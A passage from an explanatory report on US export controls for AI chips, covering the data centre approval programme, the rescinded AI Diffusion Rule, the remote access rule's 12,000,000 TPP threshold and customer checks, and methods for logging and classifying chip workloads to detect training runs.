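If each user of a chatbot receives 200 bytes of text a second, about 630 simultaneous users are enough to reach that rate.

None of this applied to a developer that published its model's weights, so a company that could not store a closed model in a local operator's data centre in Brazil could still have released the same model's weights worldwide.

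### Guards, walls and tampering

BIS based its baseline security requirements mostly on existing US standards. An approved data centre had to meet the FedRAMP High level of NIST 800-53, the US standards agency's catalogue of security controls. FedRAMP High is the government's strictest standard for cloud services that handle unclassified data. BIS added nine controls, including tests in which hired attackers try to get into the building. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm compliance every year.

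Under the programme, server areas could not have windows. Each site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or a perimeter alarm system with a response within 15 minutes. Some of the construction rules came from the Defense Department's manual for rooms where staff handle secret intelligence.

Operators also needed hardware and software that could "detect and defeat tampering", but BIS did not specify a product or test for this. The same paragraph called for procedures to prevent seizure of the chips. Guards can stop thieves, but an operator has no good defence against seizure by its host government, so promises between governments mattered more for this requirement than anything the operator could build.

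These measures keep outsiders away from the chips and models, but they do nothing about a paying customer who lies about who is using the chips.

### From rule to repeal

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, and until 15 January 2026 for the paragraphs on baseline security, AI cybersecurity and staff. On 13 May 2025, two days before the first deadline, the Commerce Department published its order not to enforce any of the rule. Commerce "announced" the rescission in the web version of its press release but only "initiated" it in the PDF. It later explained that it had only begun the process, so the rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months.

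Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, whether Commerce's order to ignore the rule was proper. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must submit a new rule to both houses before it can take effect. Commerce replied that it was only using its discretion over enforcement and had yet to make a final decision. In May 2026, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) rejected this argument. GAO reasoned that an agency may set priorities, but an order to ignore an entire rule for everyone changes companies' rights and duties. The order was therefore a rule itself, and Commerce should have submitted it to Congress. GAO also noted that Commerce itself had claimed a large positive effect on the market.

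The decision did not restart enforcement, but the law firm Pillsbury warned that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that the government has five years to pursue a violation. An exporter that sent 5,000 H100s to a Polish company without a licence in June 2026 was breaking the rule as written and relying on BIS's public promise not to enforce it.

The remote access rule ended the data centre programme on 19 November 2026. It removed the whole tier system, according to both Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Morrison Foerster note that it kept a few parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Advance approval survives only for chips going to the United Arab Emirates. These now need a licence, but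 Holland & Knight report an exception for deals that involve only certain preapproved companies.

It is unclear whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ever approved any data centres, but the circumstances suggest that it approved few or none. BIS had promised to list every approved site by name in Supplement No. 7 to Part 748 of the EAR, so the list as it stood just before 19 November 2026 would settle the question. The original programme ran for little more than three months before the AI Diffusion Rule rewrote it, and BIS confirms that it never enforced the later rule. Holland & Knight and Katten report the end of the programme without naming any operator that lost its status. There is therefore almost no evidence of how the programme's conditions would have worked in practice.

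### The argument over approved status

The Biden administration argued that the world would run its AI on American chips either way, so the United States should use the sales to raise security standards. Approved companies could expand quickly, most frontier training would stay at home, and smugglers would have fewer places to buy. The threat of losing approved status also gave BIS more leverage over operators than a fine would. BIS could revoke a company's status worldwide for a breach in one country, which would cost a large cloud company far more than the $216 million fine needed to make Larkspur's operator refuse the rental.

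Chipmakers and foreign governments objected strongly. Nvidia and AMD argued that the limits would push countries towards Chinese suppliers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate that the rule had signalled to 120 nations that they could not count on the United States for AI. Commerce came to agree and dropped the rule. *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (Swanson, 2025) lists its reasons as the burden on industry, the harm to innovation and the friction with countries placed in a second tier.

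Nvidia and AMD had sales to lose, but Microsoft's objection is harder to dismiss as self-interest, because Microsoft could have applied for universal status and its smaller foreign rivals could not. The rule never operated, so it is unknown whether buyers would have turned to China. That would have depended on how many comparable chips Chinese companies could deliver.

These complaints were mostly about the tiers and quotas. Hardly anyone objected to guards or tamper detection, and the programme of October 2024 had included security duties without any country quotas. BIS could have kept that programme when it dropped the tiers and quotas. Instead it replaced advance approval with a licence requirement that depends on who the customers are. The new requirement is stricter in one respect, because the AI Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice the new threshold as a small order without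 a licence, according to WilmerHale's comparison. But it doesn't require an operator with no restricted-country customers to keep windows out of its server halls.

The European Commission made the strongest objection, which was that the rule demoted dozens of countries to second-tier status. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* lists Iceland, Israel and much of the EU among the friendly countries left out of the top tier. A Polish operator that met every security condition could not have obtained universal status, while a German competitor with the same guards and software could have. The rule already dealt with weak governments by demanding assurances from them, which weakens the case for treating the two operators differently even if Germany's government enforces export controls better than Poland's.

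## Checking customers and who they act for

Approval under the data centre programme depended mostly on the operator's owners, buildings and staff. Under the remote access rule, which replaced it, the need for a licence depends on the operator's customers. Under the main provision, section 744.24 of the EAR, a company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer AI chips, or servers that contain them, if it has knowledge that they are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for companies from restricted countries.

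The requirement applies to the data centre, not to particular chips. Read literally, it means that once an operator is over the threshold, its suppliers need a licence for every further AI server they send to that site, even one that only a Norwegian hospital will use. An operator that rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company would therefore need BIS's approval for all future AI servers at that site.

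WilmerHale find no exception for data centres that US companies run abroad. A foreign-made product with only a small share of American content normally falls outside the EAR under the de minimis rule, but Morrison Foerster explain that a company cannot rely on this rule if it knows about the restricted use. Licence exceptions are not available. According to the National Law Review article, BIS will review licence applications case by case, so it can still approve a large rental to a Chinese company.

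### Counting to 12,000,000

Aggregate TPP is the sum across all the chips involved, so 758 H100s cross the threshold. Operators buy newer hardware in racks, cabinets that each hold 72 chips in NVIDIA's current designs, and five racks of B200s or four of B300s are enough. The 758 H100s draw about half a megawatt before cooling, whereas BIS told suppliers in its May 2025 guidance to scrutinise data centres above 10 megawatts. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, a customer could rent the 758 H100s for about $1.1 million a month.

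BIS adds together the chips used by all of an operator's restricted customers. If ten Chinese start-ups use 80 H100s each, the total is 800, which puts the operator over the threshold even though it has no large Chinese customer.

The length of a rental does not affect whether a customer exceeds the threshold, because TPP is a rate. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s for five hours exceeds it, and one that rents 700 for a year does not, although at equal efficiency the second company gets about 1,200 times as much computing. The threshold is therefore a poor measure of what a customer can train, but operators can check it from their contracts without measuring what the chips did.

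When customers share a pool of chips, it is unclear how many chips the operator has given each of them access to. Suppose an operator has 5,000 H100s that any account holder can rent by the minute, and Chinese accounts have never used more than 300 at once. The operator could be argued to have provided access to 300 chips or to all 5,000. A careful operator would set a technical cap on how many chips restricted accounts can use in total at any one time, and keep a record of the cap.

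The low threshold makes more sense as a defence against customers splitting up their rentals. A Chinese developer that wants 20,000 H100s would have to spread them over 27 data centres to stay under the limit, and training one model across 27 sites would be very slow. The 27 rentals could still run a large chatbot, however.

BIS anticipated part of this by counting "linked data centers" together. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) quotes the definition, under which a digital link is enough if the sites' networks connect them "to share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". This probably covers a cloud company's sites if its software sends jobs to whichever one is free. Two data centres that only store each other's backups probably fall outside the definition, because they do not balance workloads.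 The quoted words do not settle whether two sites count as linked when a customer rents from rival operators and connects the servers itself.

### Two sites and a reseller

A hypothetical operator has data centres in Bergen and Oslo, joined by a network that moves jobs between them. It rents 400 H100s in Bergen to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese retailer, and 1,000 in Oslo to an Irish reseller, which rents them out again. The reseller's customers include a robotics company in Shenzhen and a software company in Berlin that is training a model under contract for a carmaker in Shanghai.

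| User | Site | H100s | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese retailer | Bergen | 400 | 6,332,800 |
| Shenzhen robotics company, through the reseller | Oslo | 300 | 4,749,600 |
| Berlin company working for the Shanghai carmaker, through the reseller | Oslo | 100 | 1,583,200 |
| Total | | 800 | 12,665,600 |

The operator can see from its own contracts that one restricted customer has 6.3 million TPP, about half the limit. If it asks the reseller for a customer list, the total it can identify rises to 11.1 million, which is still allowed. The total exceeds the limit only when the operator also counts the 100 chips used by the Berlin company, whose only Chinese connection is its client. If the two sites were not linked, each would have 6.3 million TPP and nobody would need a licence.

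The Berlin chips count because the rule covers access "to or for" a restricted company. According to Holland & Knight, BIS's introduction to the rule applies this to a customer from elsewhere that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or provides models to one. To discover such a contract, an operator would have to make the reseller ask every customer about its clients and then rely on the answers, because a company register would not show it.

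Providing models is the broadest of these. A French developer might rent 5,000 H100s in Oslo and sell access to its model worldwide, with one Chinese firm among its subscribers. Many ordinary AI services would need a licence if all 5,000 chips counted as access for that subscriber, but almost none would if only the chips that answer its requests counted. The passage Holland & Knight quote contains no method for dividing the chips among subscribers, and this may be the most important thing for BIS to clarify.

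### Headquarters, parents and control

A company is restricted if it, or the ultimate parent at the top of its chain of ownership, has its headquarters in a restricted country. BIS repeated this test for chip sales in guidance in May 2026, after GAO's decision on the AI Diffusion Rule had left exporters unsure which controls still applied. Holland & Knight (2026) report that the guidance confirmed the requirement for chips already on the list before that rule.

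Headquarters are fairly easy to move. The founders of a Beijing AI company could set up a holding company in Singapore, transfer the business to it and move the head office there. The ultimate parent would then be Singaporean on paper, even if most of the engineers and the majority shareholder stayed in Beijing.

BIS tried to deal with this through the customer checks. A note to section 744.24 says the checks should establish whether any customer is subject to "direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons located or headquartered in a restricted country. According to the National Law Review article, BIS wanted to stop companies from escaping the rules through restructurings and spin-offs. The operator clearly must find the majority shareholder in Beijing. It is less clear whether that shareholder triggers the licence requirement, which still refers to headquarters and ultimate parents.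 Holland & Knight read the note as widening "ultimate parent" to include control.

The quoted words also set no minimum stake. A Chinese fund with 30% of a start-up and two of its five board seats may or may not control it. A Chinese pension fund with 1% of a listed German company is literally an indirect owner, but BIS can hardly have meant to treat that company as Chinese. An operator can reasonably record such a holding and take no further action, though it would be safer if BIS named a percentage.

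### Knowledge and refusal

The licence requirement applies only to a company with "knowledge", which under the EAR includes awareness that something is highly likely. BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that the company consciously disregarded facts it knew or deliberately avoided learning others.

In the Norwegian case, a server maker that has read the Berlin contract has actual knowledge. One that has heard only that the reseller advertises in Chinese and takes payment from Hong Kong may be aware of a high probability, depending on what else it has heard. One that asked proper questions and received a convincing forgery probably has no knowledge. The standard therefore protects a deceived company as long as it checked honestly.

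Under the note to section 744.24, BIS expects a supplier to obtain information about an operator's own customer checks and to be able to produce it. If the operator refuses or cannot provide enough information, the supplier has a red flag, meaning a warning sign that it must resolve before it ships. A supplier that ships anyway is presumed to have known of the restricted use. Previously, a supplier could ask about customers, be told the information was confidential, and ship the servers with nothing incriminating in its files.

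An operator that cannot provide the information is treated the same as one that refuses, and honest operators will sometimes be unable to provide it. The operator in Oslo may have promised its customers confidentiality, or its lawyers may advise that data protection law prevents it from sending shareholders' names to an American company. It could offer an outside auditor's certificate that restricted companies use less than the limit, without naming anyone. BIS would decide whether that is "sufficient information", and a nervous supplier might apply for a licence anyway.

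BIS can also send a company what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The company then needs a licence for the items and destinations named in the letter, whatever it knew or believed before.

### How suppliers come to police operators

These rules give chip and server suppliers a job that BIS cannot easily do itself. Before each sale, the supplier has to find out how the operator checks its customers, judge whether those checks cover the customers' owners, and refuse the sale if the operator's answers are poor. The operator has to demand the same information from its resellers so that it has evidence to show the supplier.

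Suppliers have strong reasons to take these checks seriously. In February 2026 the chip equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay the Bureau of Industry and Security about $252 million over shipments worth about $126 million. The bureau noted that twice the value of the goods is the legal maximum. If a supplier sells 1,000 H100s at an assumed $25,000 each and half the price is profit, it gains $12.5 million and risks a $50 million penalty, so the sale stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught exceeds one in four. If chips are scarce, the supplier loses almost nothing by refusing, because it can sell them to another buyer. Being strict is much harder for an operator with one very large customer, as the Larkspur example showed.

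The supplier works from documents and has no access to the operator's logs or billing system, so it can judge whether an operator has a sensible procedure but not whether the operator follows it. The supplier also loses influence after delivery. An operator that expects to buy more chips next year will keep answering its questions, but one that has no room for more may stop.

Operators also have commercial worries, because a customer list is valuable and the supplier asking for it may also sell to or own shares in their competitors. Standard certificates from independent auditors would help with this too, and would spare each operator from filling in a different questionnaire for every server supplier.

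### Chips already in the building

An operator can also need a licence because of a customer it takes on after the servers arrive. If the operator in Oslo was below the threshold when it bought its chips and the Berlin contract starts a year later, that change of use counts as an in-country transfer, and the operator itself must obtain the licence before the work starts. Morrison Foerster note that this applies to whoever holds the chips, even a company that had no part in the original import, such as one that bought the data centre second-hand.

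Suppliers have to notify operators of this. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a supplier that ships chips without a licence because none is needed must tell the recipient that using them to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to restricted companies will require one, and that whoever makes that change must apply for it. The supplier must also tell the recipient to follow BIS's guidance on knowing its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The notice costs a supplier almost nothing to send, and it would make it hard for an operator to claim later that it didn't know the rules.

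Some operators were already over the threshold on the day the rule took effect. After October 2023 Chinese companies could not buy top-category chips but apparently could rent them. The earlier National Law Review article describes how imports of AI chips surged in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand as companies built data centres to serve these Chinese customers. All four countries, along with Brazil, now also have a licence requirement of their own. An operator that was already over the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue, and a pending application is not enough.

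The penalty for missing the deadline is vague. Morrison Foerster quote the rule as saying that such operators will "face future export restrictions", which sounds more like a threat to their supply than a fine. WilmerHale point out that BIS does not say what the licence would authorise. The chips arrived lawfully, at least in the operator's view, and their use is not changing. The 90-day duty also applies to data centres that provide "significant" computing, a term BIS does not define, although it presumably means the same 12,000,000 TPP.

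In practice, an operator whose business depends on Chinese customers can apply, reduce its rentals to them below 758 H100s, or keep using the chips it has and accept that it may never get more. The last option is more attractive if its chips are newer.

### The exemption for recommender systems

Chinese shopping and video companies use systems that run on large numbers of chips to choose what each user sees. BIS exempted computing for these "commercial recommender systems" as long as someone reports the arrangement to the agency. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, and must not generate new content.

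The scope of the exemption for recommender systems depends on how "exclusively" is read. Holland & Knight describe an exemption for computing that serves only recommender systems, while WilmerHale describe one that applies when the data centre provides computing only for such a system. Suppose a Chinese video company rents 900 H100s in Oslo to rank videos and another 50 to write captions for advertisements. On the first reading, the 900 chips would be exempt and the other 50 would be far below the threshold. On the second, the company could lose the exemption for all 950 because it uses some of them for captions.

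Recommenders are also becoming less likely to fit the definition. Engineers increasingly build them with the same kinds of model that generate text, and may use a language model to summarise a video before another program ranks it. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) says that systems incorporating generative models do not qualify. A video company that improves its ranking in this way could lose the exemption even if it rents no extra chips and its users see no change.

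An operator will find the exemption hard to check because the customer can switch the same chips from ranking videos to training a language model within minutes. The operator can ask for a written promise and watch for the kind of traffic that exposed Larkspur.

### Earlier attempts to identify cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify all their foreign customers. The companies would have collected each customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, verified who the customer was and who owned it, and made their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have reported foreign customers that trained large models that could help in cyberattacks. The proposal was based on President Trump's January 2021 order against foreign hackers who rent American servers and on President Biden's Executive Order 14110.

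Commerce had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025. The revocation removed the main basis for the reports on model training. The 2021 order remained in force, so Commerce could have finalized the identity checks separately, but it appears to have left them as a proposal.

The proposal would have covered customers that the remote access rule misses. A Chinese company that rents 10,000 chips in Virginia needs no export licence, but its cloud company would have had to identify it. But the proposal was mainly about identifying customers, so a cloud company that had correctly identified a Chinese developer could usually have kept serving it.

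Customer checks reappeared in January 2026, this time as a condition of selling chips to China itself. To get a licence for H200s or similar chips, the seller must show that the Chinese buyer has export compliance procedures that include customer screening, that the sale will not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and that an independent US laboratory has tested the product. Pillsbury reports that shipments of a product to China and Macau also cannot exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States, and that the buyer's customer checks must prevent unauthorised remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security has made Chinese cloud companies responsible for keeping out users Washington objects to, in a country where American officials cannot easily carry out inspections.

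That condition is hard to enforce, but it at least tells the buyer what BIS expects. A Chinese company that wants to use 1,000 H200s needs BIS's approval whether it installs them in Shanghai or rents them in Oslo. BIS reviews both cases individually, and, oddly, a company may find it easier to get approval to own the chips than to rent them.

### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS advised in a January 2009 opinion that renting out computing power was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the Legal 500 article on supercomputing. BIS can defend the new rule without completely abandoning that advice, because the opinion concerned what the customer receives, whereas section 744.24 regulates where the hardware goes and what the operator then does with it. The EAR already treat a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim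 Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reports that BIS calls the rule a logical extension of its controls on physical chips, and justifies it by the risk that remote computing could speed up weapons programmes, support attacks on critical infrastructure or upset military balances.

An operator that switches to a new renter still has the same chips and is still renting them out. If a change of renter counts as a change of use, BIS is coming close to regulating the rental service itself, and WilmerHale doubts that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the EAR, clearly allows this. WilmerHale also notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because BIS thought it needed that power.

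Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. The bill has not become law, and if the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to start again. Failure would not cancel the remote access rule, but a company challenging the rule could argue that Congress had considered giving BIS this power and had not done so. However, the 2018 Act shields BIS from most of the usual lawsuits against agency rules, so the question may reach a court only when BIS tries to punish someone who refuses to pay.

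The dispute is sharper over the past. The rule of October 2023 required a licence for chips that were "for an entity" from a restricted country. BIS now says that this always covered chips for a data centre where such a company was the exclusive or primary remote user, which it defines as using more than half of the total computing. The older test has no minimum size, so it gives different results from the new one. If a single Chinese company is the only restricted customer:

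| H100s in the data centre | Rented to the Chinese company | Older rule, as BIS reads it | Section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | Licence needed | No licence |
| 1,000 | 300 | No licence | No licence |
| 1,000 | 800 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| 10,000 | 800 | No licence | Licence needed |

BIS has an argument based on the word "for". If a supplier shipped 1,000 chips to a building in Malaysia that an operator had put up for one Chinese client, the chips could naturally be described as being for that client. But BIS did not explain this in 2023, and many companies built data centres on the opposite assumption. The National Law Review article openly derides the claim, and its complaint about fairness is a good one even if BIS's reading is defensible.

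BIS tells companies that broke the older rule to disclose it voluntarily, which probably reduces the penalty. Bosch reported its own sales to Huawei and agreed to a penalty of half their value. Applied Materials paid twice the value of its sales, and BIS's announcement of that settlement mentions no voluntary disclosure. The two cases differed in other ways, so the gap is only a rough guide. An operator that applies for a licence by February is in an awkward position, because its application will show BIS how much it rented to Chinese companies, and perhaps that a supplier should have had a licence years ago.

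### Reactions so far

Most of the early commentary comes from law firms, whose clients have to comply. WilmerHale call the threshold notably low. Morrison Foerster identify the threshold and the way BIS adds up linked sites as issues for industry to raise. They also suggest that multi-site operators consider separating the computing that serves restricted customers from the rest. That would make the counting easier and might keep two sites from being linked, but it would also leave chips idle whenever only one group of customers was busy.

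There are signs of disagreement within the government as well. BIS said in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. WilmerHale takes this as evidence of a split over whether to issue the rule at all.

Heim and colleagues proposed customer checks for rentals like Larkspur's 20,000 chips, but the remote access rule starts to apply at less than a twenty-fifth of that size. The low threshold suits a policy of denying computing to Chinese companies generally, but it means that operators must examine many customers who pose no particular danger.

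BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the threshold or the definition of linked data centres. An operator that waits for the comment period to close before applying for a licence will have 29 days left to get one.

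## Logging how the chips are used

Customer checks mostly happen before a rental starts. They can establish that a Chinese video company is renting 900 H100s in Oslo to rank videos, a use the remote access rule exempts, but not whether the company is still using the chips that way six months later. The operator needs logs to find that out. However, "logging" can mean three different kinds of record, and a rule that requires logs without specifying which kind may produce records that don't help enforce it.

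### Security, allocation and usage

A security log records who entered the building, who signed in as an administrator and who changed a setting or a program. The operator's security team keeps it, and a customer that controls the software on its rented servers keeps a separate log for its own accounts. Investigators would check these logs if someone copied a model or removed a chip. The logs therefore help to enforce rules on theft, staff access and tampering, but they don't record what the chips were computing.

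An allocation log records which customer had which chips, and when. It comes from the billing system or from the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to free chips. Heim and colleagues report that operators bill on-demand servers in units from seconds to hours, and reserved servers in units from days to months. The remote access rule depends on this log more than on the others, because the rule's threshold is based on how many chips restricted customers have at one time.

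A monthly invoice does not show whether customers exceeded the threshold at any point in the month. If an operator's Chinese customers use a total of 360,000 H100-hours in a 30-day month, they average 500 chips, well below the 758 that exceed the threshold. But they could also have used 1,000 chips for 15 days and none for the rest. The operator needs the start and end time of every rental to distinguish these cases. Its log also covers only its own customers, so the Shenzhen robotics company in the Oslo example would appear only in the Irish reseller's log.

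Usage measurements cover the power the chips draw, the traffic on the network and how busy each chip's processing units and memory are. The operator's engineers collect them to find faults, and the landlord or electricity company may record the power separately. These measurements are relevant to rules about the kind or amount of computing, such as the exemption for recommender systems or the EU requirement to report training runs above 10^25 operations.

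Usage measurements can show that server 412 ran at full power all weekend, but the operator has to look up who was renting it. Supercomputing centres already link the two kinds of record. *Energy-aware operation of HPC systems in Germany* (2024) describes a tool, LLview, that combines job records from the scheduler with hardware readings from a separate monitoring system. The Oslo operator could do the same for the video company, as long as both systems use the same server names and their clocks agree.

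### The logging duty in Supplement No. 10

The withdrawn data centre programme explicitly required logging. Paragraph 15(b) of Supplement No. 10, which contains BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, reads: "Establish accountability for usage; generate logs and other records of usage". This included "logging and monitoring usage of third-party APIs and fine-tuning mechanisms". An API is an interface through which one program uses another, such as the connection a travel website uses to send questions to a language model.

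The paragraph doesn't specify whether "usage" means chips, customers or models. It sets no format for the logs and no interval between readings, and nobody has to review them. A separate paragraph, covered in a later section, required operators to keep their records for five years and give them to BIS on request.

An operator could have read the logging duty as requiring it to record who used a model through an API, but not what the chips were doing. The duty appeared under the heading of AI-specific cybersecurity, after a paragraph on the National Security Agency's advice for deploying AI securely, and both of its examples concerned access to models.

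Other conditions of the programme only work on a broader reading. An approved company had to count operations to stay within the 25% limit on fine-tuning, and had to tell training from inference to comply with the ban on training the most advanced models for customers from outside the allied countries. BIS gave no method for either. It was much more precise about security logs, because the NIST 800-53 controls include a family on audit records.

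An operator that wanted to comply in 2025 would have had to decide for itself what a sufficient usage log was. BIS could have filled this gap with conditions in each approval letter. A briefly worded duty at least does not tie operators to methods that may soon be outdated.

### Inferring the type of job

Workload classification uses data the operator can see to work out what kind of job the chips are doing, without reading the customer's code. Heim and colleagues suggest starting with size. Few hardware configurations can train a frontier model efficiently, so the operator can ignore most customers. It then runs known jobs on those configurations and uses the measurements to set thresholds or to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort new examples into categories. Customers declare what they plan to run, and the operator compares each declaration with the classification. It follows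 up when the two disagree or the classification is uncertain.

Much of the data already exists. In six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, commercial operators told Heim and colleagues that they often collect such measurements to improve their services.

Workloads can be classified as training or inference because training involves steps that inference does not. Inference consists only of forward passes, in which a model processes data and produces an output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, and an update, which makes those changes. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found the update especially recognisable, probably because the chip is then mostly moving data to and from memory and draws less power. Training and inference also differ over days and weeks. According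 to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training keeps thousands of chips at or near full power for days or months, while demand for inference rises and falls with users' daily and weekly routines.

The largest of the recent experiments used counters that NVIDIA builds into its chips. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran 162 jobs a total of 1,404 times on nine chip models, from a laptop processor to the B200. They read nine values once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Their classifier, a random forest that combines the votes of several hundred decision trees, was 98.2% accurate at detecting whether a chip was training a model. When it was trained on data from eight of the chip models and tested on the ninth, it was at least 99% accurate on ordinary jobs.

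Gargiulo and Kulp instead took measurements from outside the chip, by clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 jobs unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The probe took ten million readings a second, but accuracy hardly fell when they kept only one reading in 256, so an operator could use much cheaper equipment.

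Both classifiers learned from examples of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method that instead learns only what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

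This approach suits a customer with a steady, declared job, such as the video company. But it depends on an honest and complete recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle chips out of the recording, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. A customer that updates its ranking model every week might need a new recording every week.

A power meter on the whole building would be simpler to install than a probe on every chip. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. This rhythm drifts as chips slow down or warm up. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tracked it with a sonar method for following a drifting tone. The method detected at least 96% of openly conducted training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute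 recording. It needs at least two meter readings a second, which rules out ordinary billing meters.

Those figures come from simulated data. Kimpson and colleagues point out that the method detects the rhythm, not training itself, so other machinery with a similar cycle can set it off. Even the 1% false-alarm rate would give the operator about three false alarms a day, because each day contains 288 five-minute periods.

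Network traffic can show how large each job is. *LLMPrism* (2025) describes a method for operators that cannot see inside their customers' training jobs. It works because chips in the same job exchange data with each other and not with chips in other jobs. The operator records about a minute of traffic, links every pair of chips that communicated and merges the pairs into groups. Network switches cannot record traffic inside a single server, so the method needs a further step to complete each group. If the 900 chips in Oslo turned out to form one tightly connected group, the operator would have good reason to ask the video company for an explanation.

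### How far the experiments carry over

Most of these results come from one chip or one eight-chip server, running jobs the researchers ran themselves. The model in Kimpson's tests had 168 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as GPT-3. Real data centres run more varied software, and researchers have little public data to test for this. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, note that public records of real AI workloads lack detail on power. One of these records, from Microsoft, covers more than 44 million inference requests over nine days.

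Operators have not had much practice at classifying jobs either. None of the supercomputing centres in the 2024 German survey routinely used machine learning to do it. At many of them, staff still looked through the monitoring data to find faulty jobs. One centre's dashboards picked out jobs that had reserved AI chips but were not using them, which takes only a simple rule.

When training runs are rare, most of even an accurate classifier's flags can be wrong, as with the bank reports described earlier. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. If those rates held for whole jobs, and ten of an operator's 1,000 jobs were training runs, it would flag about ten real training runs and 30 other jobs, so three out of four flags would be wrong. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips with a monitor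 each would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. An operator could reduce false alarms by combining readings from many chips or waiting for a longer pattern, but the answer would take longer.

Accuracy also falls when a customer disguises its work. Rahman and Tajdari found this in their tests, as did Gargiulo and Kulp. Heim and colleagues thought even a 5% error rate might be too high if the operator reported every positive result to a regulator. That rate is more tolerable if the operator only asks the customer about each positive result.

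The categories are a bigger problem for current American law. These experiments separate training from inference and from other computing, but the remote access rule counts both training and inference towards its threshold. Its exemption depends on whether a model is a recommender or generates new content, and none of the experiments sorts jobs that way. For now, classification is more useful for rules about large training runs, such as the EU's.

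### Counting operations

Compute accounting estimates how many operations a job or customer has used, and compares the total with what the chips could have done. The basic formula is:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

Suppose a customer trains a model on 10,000 H100s. Each can perform up to 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and the training run achieves 40% of that.

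10,000 × 989.5 trillion × 0.40 ≈ 3.96 × 10^18 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (3.96 × 10^18) ≈ 25 million seconds, or roughly 290 days

The same customer would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in 29 days. These times depend heavily on the 40% figure. At 30% of peak speed, 10^26 operations would take about 390 days, and at full speed they would take 117. An operator cannot take this percentage from a standard monitoring screen, because "utilisation" there often means the share of time the chip was active. A chip can be active 95% of the time and still perform fewer than half of the operations it is capable of.

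Heim and colleagues distinguish between theoretical and empirical accounting. Theoretical accounting needs only the allocation log and is most useful for ruling customers out. Over 90 days, 10,000 H100s at full 16-bit speed could perform at most 7.7 × 10^25 operations, so a customer that had them for that time cannot have used them to train a model requiring 10^26 operations in that format. With 8-bit numbers, the ceiling doubles to 1.5 × 10^26, and the operator can no longer rule out such a training run.

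Empirical accounting uses measurements from the hardware. Counters on the chip can record how many instructions it has executed, and traffic to and from its memory also indicates how heavily the chip is used. If the customer controls all the software on a server, the operator may be unable to read those counters and have to rely on power use and network traffic instead.

Power draw is a good indicator of whether a chip was working but not of how much computation it did, because the energy needed for each operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements of NVIDIA A100s to conclude that power readings alone put only a loose limit on how many operations a chip could have performed. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose putting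 electricity meters on each server to count chip-hours rather than operations.

An operator can use chip-hours to draw up something like a set of accounts. As Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe it, the operator adds up all the uses that it has declared and someone has checked, and shows that the remainder is too small for a forbidden training run. A hypothetical data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month:

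| Use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Inference, consistent with measurements | 4,000,000 |
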